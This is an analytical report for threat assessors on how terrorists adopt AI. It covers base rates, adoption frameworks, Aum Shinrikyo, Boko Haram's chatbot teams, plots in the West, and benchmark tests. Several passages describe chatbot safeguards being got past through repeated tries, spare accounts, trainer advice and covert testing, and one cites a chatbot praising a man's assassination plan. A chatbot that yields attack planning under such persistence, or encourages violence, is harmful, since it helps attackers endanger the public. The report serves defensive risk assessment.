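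These findings don't make it possible to pick out attackers by their common traits. In Gill and colleagues' data, 40% of the lone actors were unemployed. In a hypothetical country with 50 million adults, of whom 2.5 million are unemployed and 50 will become lone attackers, the same rate would mean that 20 of the attackers are unemployed, or 1 in every 125,000 unemployed people. Most studies have no comparison group that would reveal this problem. *The Base Rate Study*, which compares 125 lone actors with a sample of the general population, warns against treating every trait in the terrorist data as a valid predictor.

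### Ranges for a threat model

The estimates below are for a lone actor who has begun serious preparation for a conventional attack in a Western country.

| Quantity | Suggested range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | Days for about 10% of actors, weeks to a year for 80%, longer for 10% | Share of spontaneous attacks; recent US plots |
| Attacks per actor | About 1 | Most attackers die or are caught |
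| Plot becomes an attack | 30% to 75% | US mass-casualty plots; European plots |
| Attack kills someone | 25% to 35% | HSToday and European data |
| Plot kills someone | 8% to 26% | The two rows above, multiplied |
| Someone else learns of the intention or plan | 25% to 60% | The three leakage studies |

The split in preparation times is a judgement that combines two datasets, so an assessor should try other splits. The assessor should also use a lower chance of success for weapons that are hard to make. Only one of the 21 Europeans who downloaded manuals (5%) killed anyone with a bomb. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to 24%. That range is probably too high for a biological weapon, because the work is harder and there is no comparable record of lone successes.

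Patient planners are rare but need a separate row. Breivik was responsible for one of the 98 European plots and about 40% of the deaths. If AI made one more plotter in a hundred as deadly as he was, average deaths per plot would rise from about 2.0 to 2.8, while the overall failure rate would hardly change.

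## Predicting which technologies they will adopt

A plot's chance of success depends partly on which tools the attacker chooses, and an AI system can change that chance only if the attacker uses it. Terrorism researchers have proposed several frameworks for predicting which tools will appeal to attackers. An assessor can use these frameworks to estimate how many attackers will adopt a given AI system and what they will use it for.

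### The frameworks

In 2007, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman listed nine qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists. Their acronym, MURDEROUS, stands for multi-purpose, undetectable, removable (easy to carry), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, later proposed lethal empowerment theory. She expects violent groups to adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable, especially when several new technologies reinforce one another. Dynamite is one of her main examples. According to a War on the Rocks review of her book, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This fits the idea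 that attackers use what they can easily get, although the factories may also have been near the cities and mines where conflict was most likely.

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin sorted these 19 qualities into three categories in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (CTC Sentinel, 2026). *Capability* is what a tool can do, or what the attacker believes it can do. *Availability* is how easily the attacker can get and use the tool, including its price and the danger of detection. *Effect* is what the tool achieves, both physically and in the minds of the people the attacker hopes to frighten or win over.

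Glazzard and colleagues point out that nobody has tested and validated either of the original lists. The qualities can't all be necessary, because terrorists use suicide vests, which are not safe for the wearer. A proper test would have to include cheap, simple tools that terrorists ignored. Without them, a list based on popular weapons will seem to predict those weapons very well. The three categories are best used as headings for an assessor's judgement, because adding up scores under them would give a false impression of precision.

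### Chatbots and laboratory tools

Chatbots do best on availability, since many are free and using one takes no training. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, counted 368,944 text-generation models on the download site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, though many are probably variants of one another. Access is poorer in some of the places where terrorism is worst. Only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025, and fewer than 20% in Mozambique.

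The risk of detection differs more between AI systems than the price does. A company may report a plotter who uses its chatbot, but nobody monitors a model he runs on his own computer. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke, 2026) quotes a user of an Islamic State chat server who recommended local models because AI companies "may report you to the feds". Detection should have its own entry in assessments, because Glazzard and colleagues put "undetectable" under availability and "concealable" under capability, and an assessor who follows their scheme could easily miss the difference between company-run and local models.

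Glazzard and colleagues find that chatbots make research, translation and propaganda faster but do not yet give terrorists new abilities. A chatbot's mistakes may also mislead a plotter. Glazzard and colleagues use the term "false affordance" for a tool that appears to offer something it cannot deliver. Such a tool could still raise the rate of attempted attacks by making them seem easier.

A chatbot's effect is harder to judge because it depends on what the user does with its help. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that producing more propaganda will win many more recruits. People often resist persuasion, everyone else can produce more content too, and supporters may regard machine-made material as inauthentic.

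An AI tool for designing or planning biological experiments may be free, but the user also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, finds that a lack of these skills is still a significant barrier for non-experts, although it also cites an analysis arguing that researchers overstate this barrier. The possible harm is enormous, which would attract someone who wants mass death but deter most groups that have supporters to lose.

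| | Chatbot run by a company | Model on the attacker's own computer | AI tool that needs laboratory skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Faster research, translation and planning | Similar help, usually from a weaker model | Possibly large, but only for someone who can do the physical work |
| Availability | High where people are online | High for people with suitable equipment and some technical confidence | Low, because the software is the easy part |
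| Danger of detection | The company may notice | Low while using the model | Suppliers and colleagues may notice |
| Effect | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Attractive to a few people, repellent to most groups |
| Expected adoption | Common | Common among cautious users | Rare |

The entries in the last row are judgements about how many attackers will use a tool, not about how much harm will follow.

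### How groups choose weapons and learn to use them

Records of past attacks support the idea that terrorists prefer familiar tools. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations, for which a failed new weapon is an embarrassment and a waste of scarce resources. Testing a new weapon also gives the authorities more chances to find the group.

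Groups still differ in which familiar weapon they choose. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017) used data on more than 350 terrorist organisations to test whether a group's goals and size explain its preference for guns or bombs. A gunman takes more risk than someone who leaves a bomb, so a group with few recruits should avoid relying on guns. Guns are also more precise, and a group that wants to keep order in a territory needs them. Koehler-Derrick and Milton found that both goals and resources affected the choice, but militias and groups with goals beyond national borders did not fit the theory.

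This reasoning suggests that small groups would value AI tools that let them attack without exposing their members. It applies less well to a lone actor who expects to attack only once, since he doesn't need to preserve anyone for later attacks. That may be one reason guns are so common in lone attacks, even though a lone actor has the fewest people to spare.

Getting a technology is easier than learning to use it well. Brian Jackson, who led a RAND study of how terrorist groups learn, argues that successful innovation takes both explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Michael Kenney, another terrorism researcher, considers practical experience far more valuable than abstract technical knowledge. Broekaert and Clarke describe, for example, how Islamic State improved its vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria through trial and error. Towards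 the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, the bombs became worse and killed fewer people, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. Much of their skill was lost with them, though any written instructions could have survived.

Islamic State's drones show how far a group can get with ordinary technology. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Emil Archambault, whose research Broekaert and Clarke cite, found that the group innovated in four ways. It used drones to drop explosives, used them for observation during other attacks, made them central to its propaganda, and built the programme without a state sponsor. Many analysts had dismissed early warnings about terrorist drones. One of them, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, later explained that they had imagined terrorists using drones as the United States did, and expected American aircraft to shoot the drones down. Islamic State adapted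 small drones instead of trying to copy the Predator. An assessor could make the same mistake with AI by asking only whether terrorists can build or run the most advanced systems.

Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption in four phases. First, a group's early experiments go badly. It then improves its methods while the commercial product also gets better. In the third phase, effective use rises sharply. Finally, the authorities respond and both sides adapt. If they are right, clumsy use of AI today is weak evidence that terrorists will still be clumsy with it in a few years.

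The early phase looks the same whether or not a breakthrough follows. Analysts have long discussed terrorists using self-driving cars to deliver explosives, but by 2026 this had not happened. Broekaert and Clarke themselves say that earlier assessments of virtual and augmented reality did not account for how Islamic State adopts technology. The four phases describe the adoption of drones well, but an assessor cannot use them to predict which of today's experiments will succeed, or when.

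Islamic State supporters tend to try a technology before the organisation approves it. They began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023 and argued the following year over whether their religion allowed it. Some blurred the face of an AI-generated newsreader, apparently to respect a prohibition on creating images of living beings. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's Afghan branch published an article that called using AI a personal religious duty. It then withdrew that claim but left the rest of the article in circulation. The article's advice was mostly mundane, such as using AI to think of ideas for a halal business. Supporters' online activity is therefore a better early sign of adoption than official statements, though most supporters will never attack anyone.

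### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was the main exception to the preference for cheap, simple weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly from interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises and adds to its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

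Shoko Asahara founded the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

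Aum was willing to spend millions more on weapons. Some of its projects were fantasies. Members researched earthquake machines in Nikola Tesla's archive, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Its biological programme was more serious but no more successful. In 1990, members made large amounts of what they hoped was botulinum toxin. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects, but the cult still sprayed it near Narita airport, the parliament, two American naval bases and other targets. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and one member who fell into a tank of the liquid nearly drowned but was otherwise unharmed. The authorities did not notice the spraying.

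The cult tried anthrax next. In 1993, it spread its product from the roof of a building in a residential area, and neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's most famous attack in 1995. Bleek concludes that the anthrax programme apparently harmed no people.

Aum's chemical programme succeeded where the biological one had failed. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, trying to kill judges hearing a case against the cult, and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch. Danzig said at the launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". This is a good reason to assess chemical and biological weapons separately,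 although AI developers often combine them.

Many of the cult's problems were organisational. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the attacks, and some drove the trucks. These leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the nuclear and chemical programmes, blame unchecked fantastical thinking, constraints the cult imposed on itself for ideological reasons, and capricious leadership.

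Even lax policing considerably delayed Aum. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 for buying land fraudulently, the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992. It also avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace an order. Aum was therefore sensitive to the risk of getting caught too early, even though it was trying to start the apocalypse.

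Fox News quotes a rule of thumb from the study that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum took much longer than the rule's estimate for chemists. It was building chemical weapons facilities by the autumn of 1990 and carried out its first mass killing with sarin in June 1994. The rule may be reasonable for the technical work alone, but a threat model also has to allow for the arrests, panics and changes of plan that interrupt that work.

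Aum's biological weapons would have scored very low for reliability and simplicity under MURDEROUS, and most groups would have given up after the first failures. Neither MURDEROUS nor Cronin's list includes persistence, which Danzig and colleagues consider essential to the cult's eventual success with sarin. But Aum also moved towards what worked, eventually replacing its biological efforts with chemical ones. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

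Better technical advice would not have solved all of Aum's problems. The cult ignored evidence that its toxin did not work, and leaders who exaggerated their results to Asahara might not have passed on a chatbot's criticism. A smaller, more honest group with the same goal could benefit much more from such advice. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite its impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. Aum's failure makes success by a poorly equipped novice seem unlikely, but a single case is little evidence about what a better-run group could do.

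### The case against alarm

Glazzard and colleagues think analysts often overstate the risk of terrorists misusing generative AI. They argue in part that when governments spend money and attention on hypothetical AI attacks, they have less for other counterterrorism work and for countering hostile states and criminal gangs, which may be more dangerous users of AI. This argument is strong for police and intelligence budgets but weaker for AI developers, because a company that cancelled a filter for biological weapons would not give the savings to the police. Even for governments, the argument depends on how much risk each extra pound removes, which Glazzard and colleagues do not estimate.

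Glazzard and colleagues also worry that a fear sounds more plausible as more people repeat it, and that politicians may then act on it. Their main example is the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. President Obama warned in 2009 that a terrorist attack could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". As of May 2026, they write, nobody could confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists had turned to knives and vehicles, and had begun to livestream their attacks.

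How much these false alarms should count depends on how confident the forecasters were. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum's attacks, several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty WMD attack within five or ten years. If a forecaster in 1995 gave a 90% chance of an attack that killed thousands within ten years, and the risk stayed constant, the chance of thirty years without one would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The absence of such an attack therefore nearly refutes that forecast. If the forecaster had said 50%, the chance would be 0.5³, or one in eight, which makes the forecast look too high but is not strong enough evidence to dismiss it.

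The list of failed warnings is also selective. Researchers were right to worry about livestreaming, as Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge, and others were right to warn about drones. Terrorists have generally been quick to adopt new means of communication and slower to adopt new weapons. Chatbots complicate this distinction because the same product can translate propaganda and help plan an attack.

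CSIS reaches a similar conclusion to Glazzard and colleagues, but it quotes their article, so the two are not entirely independent. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and expect less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent. But they treat cults and nihilists who want mass death as a greater biological danger than ordinary terrorist groups.

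Broekaert and Clarke are somewhat more worried. They consider it almost certain that more Islamic State-inspired attackers will ask chatbots for advice on planning attacks. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe but has only a moderate effect on more likely uses, such as propaganda and planning, although small efficiency gains can add up. They do not estimate how large the combined gains might become.

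### Whether cheap AI fits the habit

Terrorists prefer cheap and simple tools. That was a reason to expect little interest in AI systems when those systems were expensive and difficult to use, but it is now a reason to expect interest in chatbots. Glazzard and colleagues accept that chatbots are cheap and easy to use, and say they do not expect terrorists to avoid them. Their scepticism is better understood as doubt about how much chatbots will help.

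Once most plotters use chatbots, an assessor should focus on estimating how much the chatbots help, because further adoption can change the number of deadly plots only slightly. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 plots kill someone without AI, and that 80 of the 100 plotters start using a chatbot. If it raises their chance of killing someone from 20% to 22%, the number of deadly plots rises to 21.6. If the other 20 plotters also used it, the number would be 22. But if the chatbot raised the chance to 30%, the number would reach 28 with only the original 80 users.

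*Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a blog post from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), compares today's potentially lethal digital technologies to dynamite rather than nuclear weapons. The comparison fits how easy they are to obtain, but a chatbot asked about a physical attack provides only advice, not a finished explosive like dynamite.

The comparison is closer for cyberattacks, because AI can write and run the software itself. The lack of destructive cyberattacks by terrorists is therefore a poor guide to the future, unless they avoided such attacks because bombs frighten people more.

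A preference for simple tools doesn't limit how many people an attack can kill. The September 11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. An assessor should therefore consider whether AI could help people combine familiar methods, as well as whether it could give them new weapons.

AI tools that need laboratory skill should have a separate row with a low adoption rate. The assessor should base that rate on the small number of people who want mass death and estimate how many of them could do the laboratory work. The general preference for simple weapons is a poor basis because the people most likely to use such tools, like Aum, do not share it. The assessor should revise the estimate if automated laboratories take over the physical steps, since a tool that now requires years of practice could then become almost as easy to use as a chatbot.

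## Checking the model against recorded terrorist use of AI

If terrorists like cheap, simple tools, some of them should already be using chatbots, and by late 2026 there was good evidence that they were. The evidence comes from interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, an analysis of a dozen plots in Europe and North America, and a tracker of publicly reported cases. An assessor can use it to check assumptions about adoption. Using it to estimate uplift is much harder, because the assessor also needs some idea of what the same attackers would have done without AI.

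### Boko Haram's AI teams

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of how Boko Haram uses AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They came from both main factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of Islamic State's network, and its rival JAS. ADF Magazine adds that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Researchers had previously relied mostly on what such groups leave online, which overstates how much of their AI use is propaganda, because propaganda is the part they want people to see. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she had worked on the group for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust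 before people would talk.

She found that both factions had set up teams to consult chatbots on behalf of commanders. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports teams of five to 20 people. One former commander described a team of 23 working in a solar-powered room, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the team, who passed back the answers.

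Foreign trainers, including some with links to Islamic State, taught selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts, and gave further advice when a chatbot refused a request.

The teams asked for help before, during and after attacks. They asked about captured weapons they did not recognise, faulty equipment, explosives, tactics, and why an attack had failed. One former fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and said it had learned from AI that sending 20 was sometimes better. Some interviewees were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the group's use of AI remained conventional.

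In these accounts, persistence means something different for a team than for a lone actor. The teams had several chatbots, spare accounts and outside technical support, so a refusal mostly delayed them. If one operator died or lost interest, another could take over the laptop. A threat model that represents terrorists only as individuals, each of whom might give up, would badly underestimate a group like this.

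### The date of the evidence

Press accounts differ on when Juelich did the interviews, which matters because chatbots and their safeguards change quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025. But the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), based partly on a conversation with Juelich, gives 2025 and 2026. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* and Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) also place them within the year before publication.

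The later dates are more likely. The earlier ones probably come from confusing when the interviews took place with the period the interviewees described. Most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024. Chow dates the latest use to mid-2025, which is also when France 24 says the last interview took place. However, ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so either a few of them left later or some of the most recent accounts are second-hand.

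The study is therefore mainly evidence about the chatbots and safeguards of 2024. Newer models can give better advice, and their developers say they have strengthened the safeguards. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would still work.

### How much the chatbots helped

Former members said that AI had made their bombs more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. HSToday notes that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage, according to which several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have allowed. Nobody has compared those operations with what the group would have managed without chatbots, so this claim may be true but is untested. Google disputes even the more modest claims. A spokesman told The New York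 Times that its experts had found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the spokesman was presumably referring only to Google's own chatbot.

The trainers make it harder to tell whether chatbots helped improve the bombs. Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups along the same routes that have long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If the people who brought the laptops, or other visitors, also knew how to build better bombs, the bombs could have improved without useful advice from a chatbot. A fighter who saw the laptops and the better bombs arrive together could not easily tell whether the chatbot or the visitors caused the improvement.

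Memory and selection add further error. One former commander claimed that the group had received answers to everything it asked, while others described refusals. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate its sophistication or play down their own part in it. Judging by a figure that Juelich gave Al Jazeera, some findings rest on only about ten of the 27 interviewees. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but she could not have interviewed a bomb-maker who died after following a chatbot's bad advice, so the accounts probably include too few failures.

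Some of the findings are better supported than this suggests. Members of two rival factions described dedicated teams and foreign trainers, and they had little reason to coordinate their stories. An assessor can be fairly confident about how the group organised its use of AI, but much less confident about what the group gained from it.

### A dozen plots in Europe and North America

Boko Haram is an insurgency with territory and money, so its AI teams are a poor guide to a lone plotter in Europe or North America. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (October 2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, studies that kind of attacker. The centre's researchers looked for plots there in which people had used generative AI operationally, and set aside its use for propaganda.

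ICCT counts "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025 but says that it analyses twelve. The most likely explanation is that the two counts use slightly different criteria. The eleven are "terrorist and extremist" plots from that period, whereas the twelve are "violent plots" that chatbots supported, so one older or less clearly ideological case would account for the difference. It could also be an editing error. Either way, the counts cover nearly the same plots, so an assessor should not add them together.

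ICCT chose these plots because they involved AI, so they can show how attackers use AI, but not what share of attackers use it or whether it makes them more successful. The public details can also be very limited. ICCT begins with a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police have alleged only that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning" of an attack.

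Broekaert and Webber have compiled a separate database of plots from 2025, described in Small Wars Journal. They found people using AI to learn about subjects from explosives to avoiding detection, to make images of a planned attack, and to refine their tactics through conversation. A search engine could provide much of the same information. The images are new, but they probably would not make an attack much more likely to succeed, although they might make it feel more real to the person planning it. The conversations seem the most likely to help, since a plotter can ask follow-up questions.

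Twelve plots would be too few to measure the effect even if every detail were public. In the European data on lone actors from before chatbots, 24% of plots killed someone. If three of the twelve plots did too, the rate would be almost the same, at 25%. But with so small a sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%, so AI could have more than doubled the share of plots that killed someone or cut it by three quarters.

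ICCT's count is also probably far too low as a measure of use. The figures for foiled plots imply about 41 terrorist plots in the United States in 2025. If half of those plotters had asked a chatbot about their plans, there would be about 20 cases in one country in one year, nearly twice what ICCT found on two continents in almost two years. Police don't always search for chatbot conversations or publish what they find. As they search more often, and as more people use chatbots to look things up, the count will rise even if AI gives attackers no advantage.

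### Compared with a search engine

Individual cases give a better idea of what AI changed. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before explosives in the vehicle went off, slightly injuring seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and guns. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. A soldier with his training could almost certainly have found the same information with a search engine, so the chatbot probably saved him a little time.

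Livelsberger may not belong in a count of terrorists. A brief by Black Eagle Group, an obscure publisher of threat intelligence, reports that FBI records class the explosion as a suicide or stunt, not as terrorism. In the notes he left, Livelsberger called it a wake-up call for the country, but he also wrote about his distress over the people he had lost in war.

Guy Bartkus was more clearly an ideological actor. He bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, killing himself and injuring four people, because he thought it wrong to bring anyone into existence without their consent. According to the FBI, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. But prosecutors alleged that another man who shared his views had sent him chemicals and stayed at his house to run experiments with him. The chatbot may have provided some of the advice a human adviser would have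 given, while the accomplice supplied materials and labour. Without the accomplice's help, better answers from the chatbot might not have been enough for Bartkus to carry out the attack.

An older case illustrates how a chatbot might encourage an attacker, apart from any information it provides. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow he meant to use to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail had already applied for jobs that would have brought him close to the royal family, so the chatbot probably did not give him the idea. It may still have strengthened his resolve, which a search engine would not have done. An assessor would have to model that as an effect on the attempt rate.

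The best-documented practical help AI gave Boko Haram was with crossing a trench, not with a weapon. The trench surrounded a Nigerian military base and had stopped fighters on motorcycles, who asked AI how to get across before they attacked again. Anyone can find general advice on jumping a motorcycle, and, as The New York Times points out, learning to do so is not inherently harmful. A chatbot can also apply that advice to a particular trench. That advantage is real but hard to measure, because a group with good riders and a few weeks to practise might have crossed the trench without AI.

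### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation that also tests how AI models respond to terrorists' questions. Its tracker contains more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", according to its announcement, republished by the German crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are "linked to more than 70 deaths".

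A death can be linked to AI without being caused by it. If a killer asked a chatbot about ammunition and then used a gun he already knew how to fire, his victims' deaths would be linked to AI even if the answer changed nothing. To estimate how many of the 70 deaths AI caused, an assessor has to assume what would have happened without it. The last column below uses the earlier example's assumption that 20% of plots kill someone without AI. It also treats the number of plots and the number of deaths in each deadly plot as unaffected by AI.

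| Chance that a plot kills someone, with AI | Share of deadly plots due to AI | Deaths due to AI, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0 |
| 22% | 2 in 22 | About 6 |
| 30% | 10 in 30 | About 23 |

The tracker is consistent with every row, and also with higher numbers if AI persuaded people to attack who otherwise would not have.

Some of the cases may also not be ideological. The tracker covers "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", and the headline figures do not separate them. A school shooting such as the one in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, could count as mass violence whatever the attacker believed. The cases average a little over two deaths each, but one or two attacks could account for most of the total, so removing a single non-ideological case might change that total greatly. An assessor who needs a figure for ideological actors should review each case and calculate the total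 with and without ambiguous ones like Las Vegas.

Even if AI had caused all 70 deaths, they would equal about 1% of the 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025. AI's actual effect could be larger, because a list of public cases can easily miss what happens on a battlefield. If chatbots had added 2% to terrorism deaths in countries at war, where nearly all such deaths occur, the increase would be about 110 deaths a year, more than the 70 in the announcement. Nobody would notice that increase by examining attacks one at a time.

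### Criminals who want money

Profit-seeking actors used the same chatbots in the same years. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance-baiting scams, in which criminals gain people's trust online and then take their money. From late 2024 into 2025, its researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily operations. AI helped the syndicates with language, fake media and automation, but they still relied heavily on coerced workers.

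No comparable figure exists for terrorists, and Boko Haram's commanders kept most of their fighters away from chatbots. This difference fits the work that scammers and armed groups do. A scam is mostly conversation, so every worker who can write faster can bring in more money. An armed group has less use for thousands of answers and more reason to worry that a careless fighter will expose it. Counting users would therefore make Boko Haram look reluctant to adopt AI, even though it had dedicated staff and outside training.

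The scammers and Boko Haram both worried about surveillance but responded differently. The scammers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Boko Haram used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek alongside American ones, on laptops with encryption and privacy tools. It probably had less to fear from the Chinese authorities than the scammers did. An actor's motive is a poor guide to which company's chatbot it will avoid, and an assessor would do better to ask who is likely to be looking for the actor.

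Criminals' spending can also make AI more useful to ideological actors. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes a market in which organised criminals can buy language models without safeguards, and reports that generative AI has lowered the technical skill needed for a range of cybercrimes. Few ideological actors could pay to develop such a model, but many could afford access to one. The assessor should therefore link the rows for the two groups, so that if criminal demand makes unrestricted models cheaper or better, the expected adoption among ideological actors also rises.

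### What the sceptics can still say

Juelich's study found that at least one major jihadist group was using AI for military work in 2024 and had built an organisation around it. This contradicts the common view that jihadists adopt AI slowly and use it mainly for propaganda. ASIS International quotes her inference that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, since the movement shares technical knowledge across its branches. The inference is plausible, but it does not extend to groups without a patron like Islamic State.

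The study does not refute the narrower argument of Glazzard and colleagues that chatbots speed up terrorists' work without giving them new abilities. They could accept every account in the study and reply that experienced fighters would have solved the same problems a little later without chatbots. An AFP interview with Juelich, published by eNCA as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, mentions two other sources of help, the internet and the expertise of foreign and local fighters. But speed can matter in a war, because a group that solves a problem in a day instead of a month can attack again before the army has repaired its defences.

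Because the group rationed access, a researcher could in principle measure some of the effect by comparing commanders' attacks before and after training with attacks over the same period by commanders not yet trained. If deaths per attack rose from four to six in the first group and from four to five in the second, the training would account for about one extra death per attack, rather than the full increase of two. This estimate would still combine the chatbot's effect with that of everything else the trainers taught, and the group's leaders may have sent their best commanders first.

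Chat logs would help to separate the two, because they show what a user knew before each answer and what he asked next. AI companies hold those logs, but the reports that might show how an attack turned out are classified and held by intelligence agencies. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that nobody has a way to combine this information safely, and has proposed a centre where governments and companies could do so.

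For now, the recorded cases justify larger changes to an assessor's estimates of adoption than to her estimates of uplift. For an armed group with ties to Islamic State, she should assume a trained team that uses several chatbots and tries again after a refusal. For a lone plotter in a country where chatbots are common, she should assume he will probably consult one, whether or not police report it. Her range for how much the answers raise his chance of success should include zero, and the top of that range should come from tests of what chatbots can do for such a person.

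## Measuring what help a determined user can get

An assessor can look for that upper limit in tests of what a chatbot will say when a user asks for help with an attack, and in trials that compare what people achieve with and without a chatbot. Both leave out the attacker's motive, because professional testers and paid trial volunteers don't share an ideological actor's goals or face the same risks.

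### What chatbots will say

In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). Each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties and two for attacks on the electricity grid. The requests triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still obtained the plans. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of the experts commanded a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

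GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but in its tests the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The weeks or months seem to be an estimate, because the investigators tested only chatbots.

The investigators tried each chatbot once, ABC News reports. Their four successes in four tries are consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. The tests are strong evidence that a capable and patient person could get a plan in spring 2026, but much weaker evidence about how often other people would succeed.

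Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests more models with far less effort on each. The organisation sent 27 models requests in English based on real terrorist uses of AI, covering 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse in its catalogue. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up or retry after a refusal. The total of almost 2,500 seems to count responses from all the models, which would be about 90 per model, or three or four for each kind of misuse. The organisation graded whether each model refused and whether its response gave usable help beyond what web searches would easily find.

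The benchmark's first edition, published on 1 July 2026, gives several percentages that measure different things. That month, the German broadcaster DW reported on how often models give extremists "useful" information. The closest measure to that is in the first row below.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About a third | Responses that gave usable help beyond a web search |
| 43% | Responses that were not full refusals |
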